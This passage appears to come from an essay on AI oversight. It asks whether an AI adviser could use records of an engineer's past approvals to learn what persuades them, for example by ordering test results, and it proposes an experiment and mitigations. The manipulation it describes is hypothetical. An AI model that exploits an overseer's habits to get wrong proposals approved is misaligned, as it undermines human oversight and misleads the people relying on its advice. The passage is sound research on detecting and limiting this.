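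That record shows how the overseer behaves. Suppose an engineer approves 80% of an adviser's proposals when the test results come first and 60% when they come last, but has never noticed the habit. The adviser would need about 80 proposals in each order to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take eight working weeks at four proposals a day. It could then predict this reaction better than the engineer could, without knowing the engineer's age, politics or personality.

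The adviser also gets much better feedback than the overseer. It learns immediately whether the overseer approved a proposal, while the overseer may never learn whether the approval was a mistake. Over the same 160 proposals, the adviser could learn a lot about what persuades the engineer, who might learn almost nothing about when the adviser is wrong.

There is little evidence on what an adviser gains from long acquaintance with a listener. Carrella and colleagues cite an estimate that a computer model with 300 of a person's Facebook likes can predict their personality better than their spouse can. That supports the idea that a long record reveals a great deal, but predicting someone's personality is easier than changing their mind. Kalla's eight-week experiment tested whether the effects of hints about one economic policy add up, not whether an adviser can learn which arguments work on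 a particular person. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt better understood by a sycophantic AI over three weeks, but that doesn't show that the AI could predict their decisions.

A direct test would give the same adviser to two groups of overseers for several months and let it use its record of their past decisions with only one group. If the tasks had known answers, the researchers could compare how many right and wrong recommendations each group accepted. An adviser that knows an overseer well can also explain a good plan more clearly, so a higher acceptance rate alone would not show manipulation. It would be worrying if acceptance rose more for wrong recommendations than for right ones.

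Until somebody runs such a test, an organisation could limit what its adviser learns about each overseer. It could delete the record of approvals, or have different people review the adviser's work in an unpredictable order. Han Fei advised rulers to hide their wishes for the same reason. Without a record, however, an adviser may repeat mistakes that the overseer has already corrected. These measures also don't address a reward model trained on other people's reactions, which can work without information about this overseer as long as the overseer reacts much as those people did.
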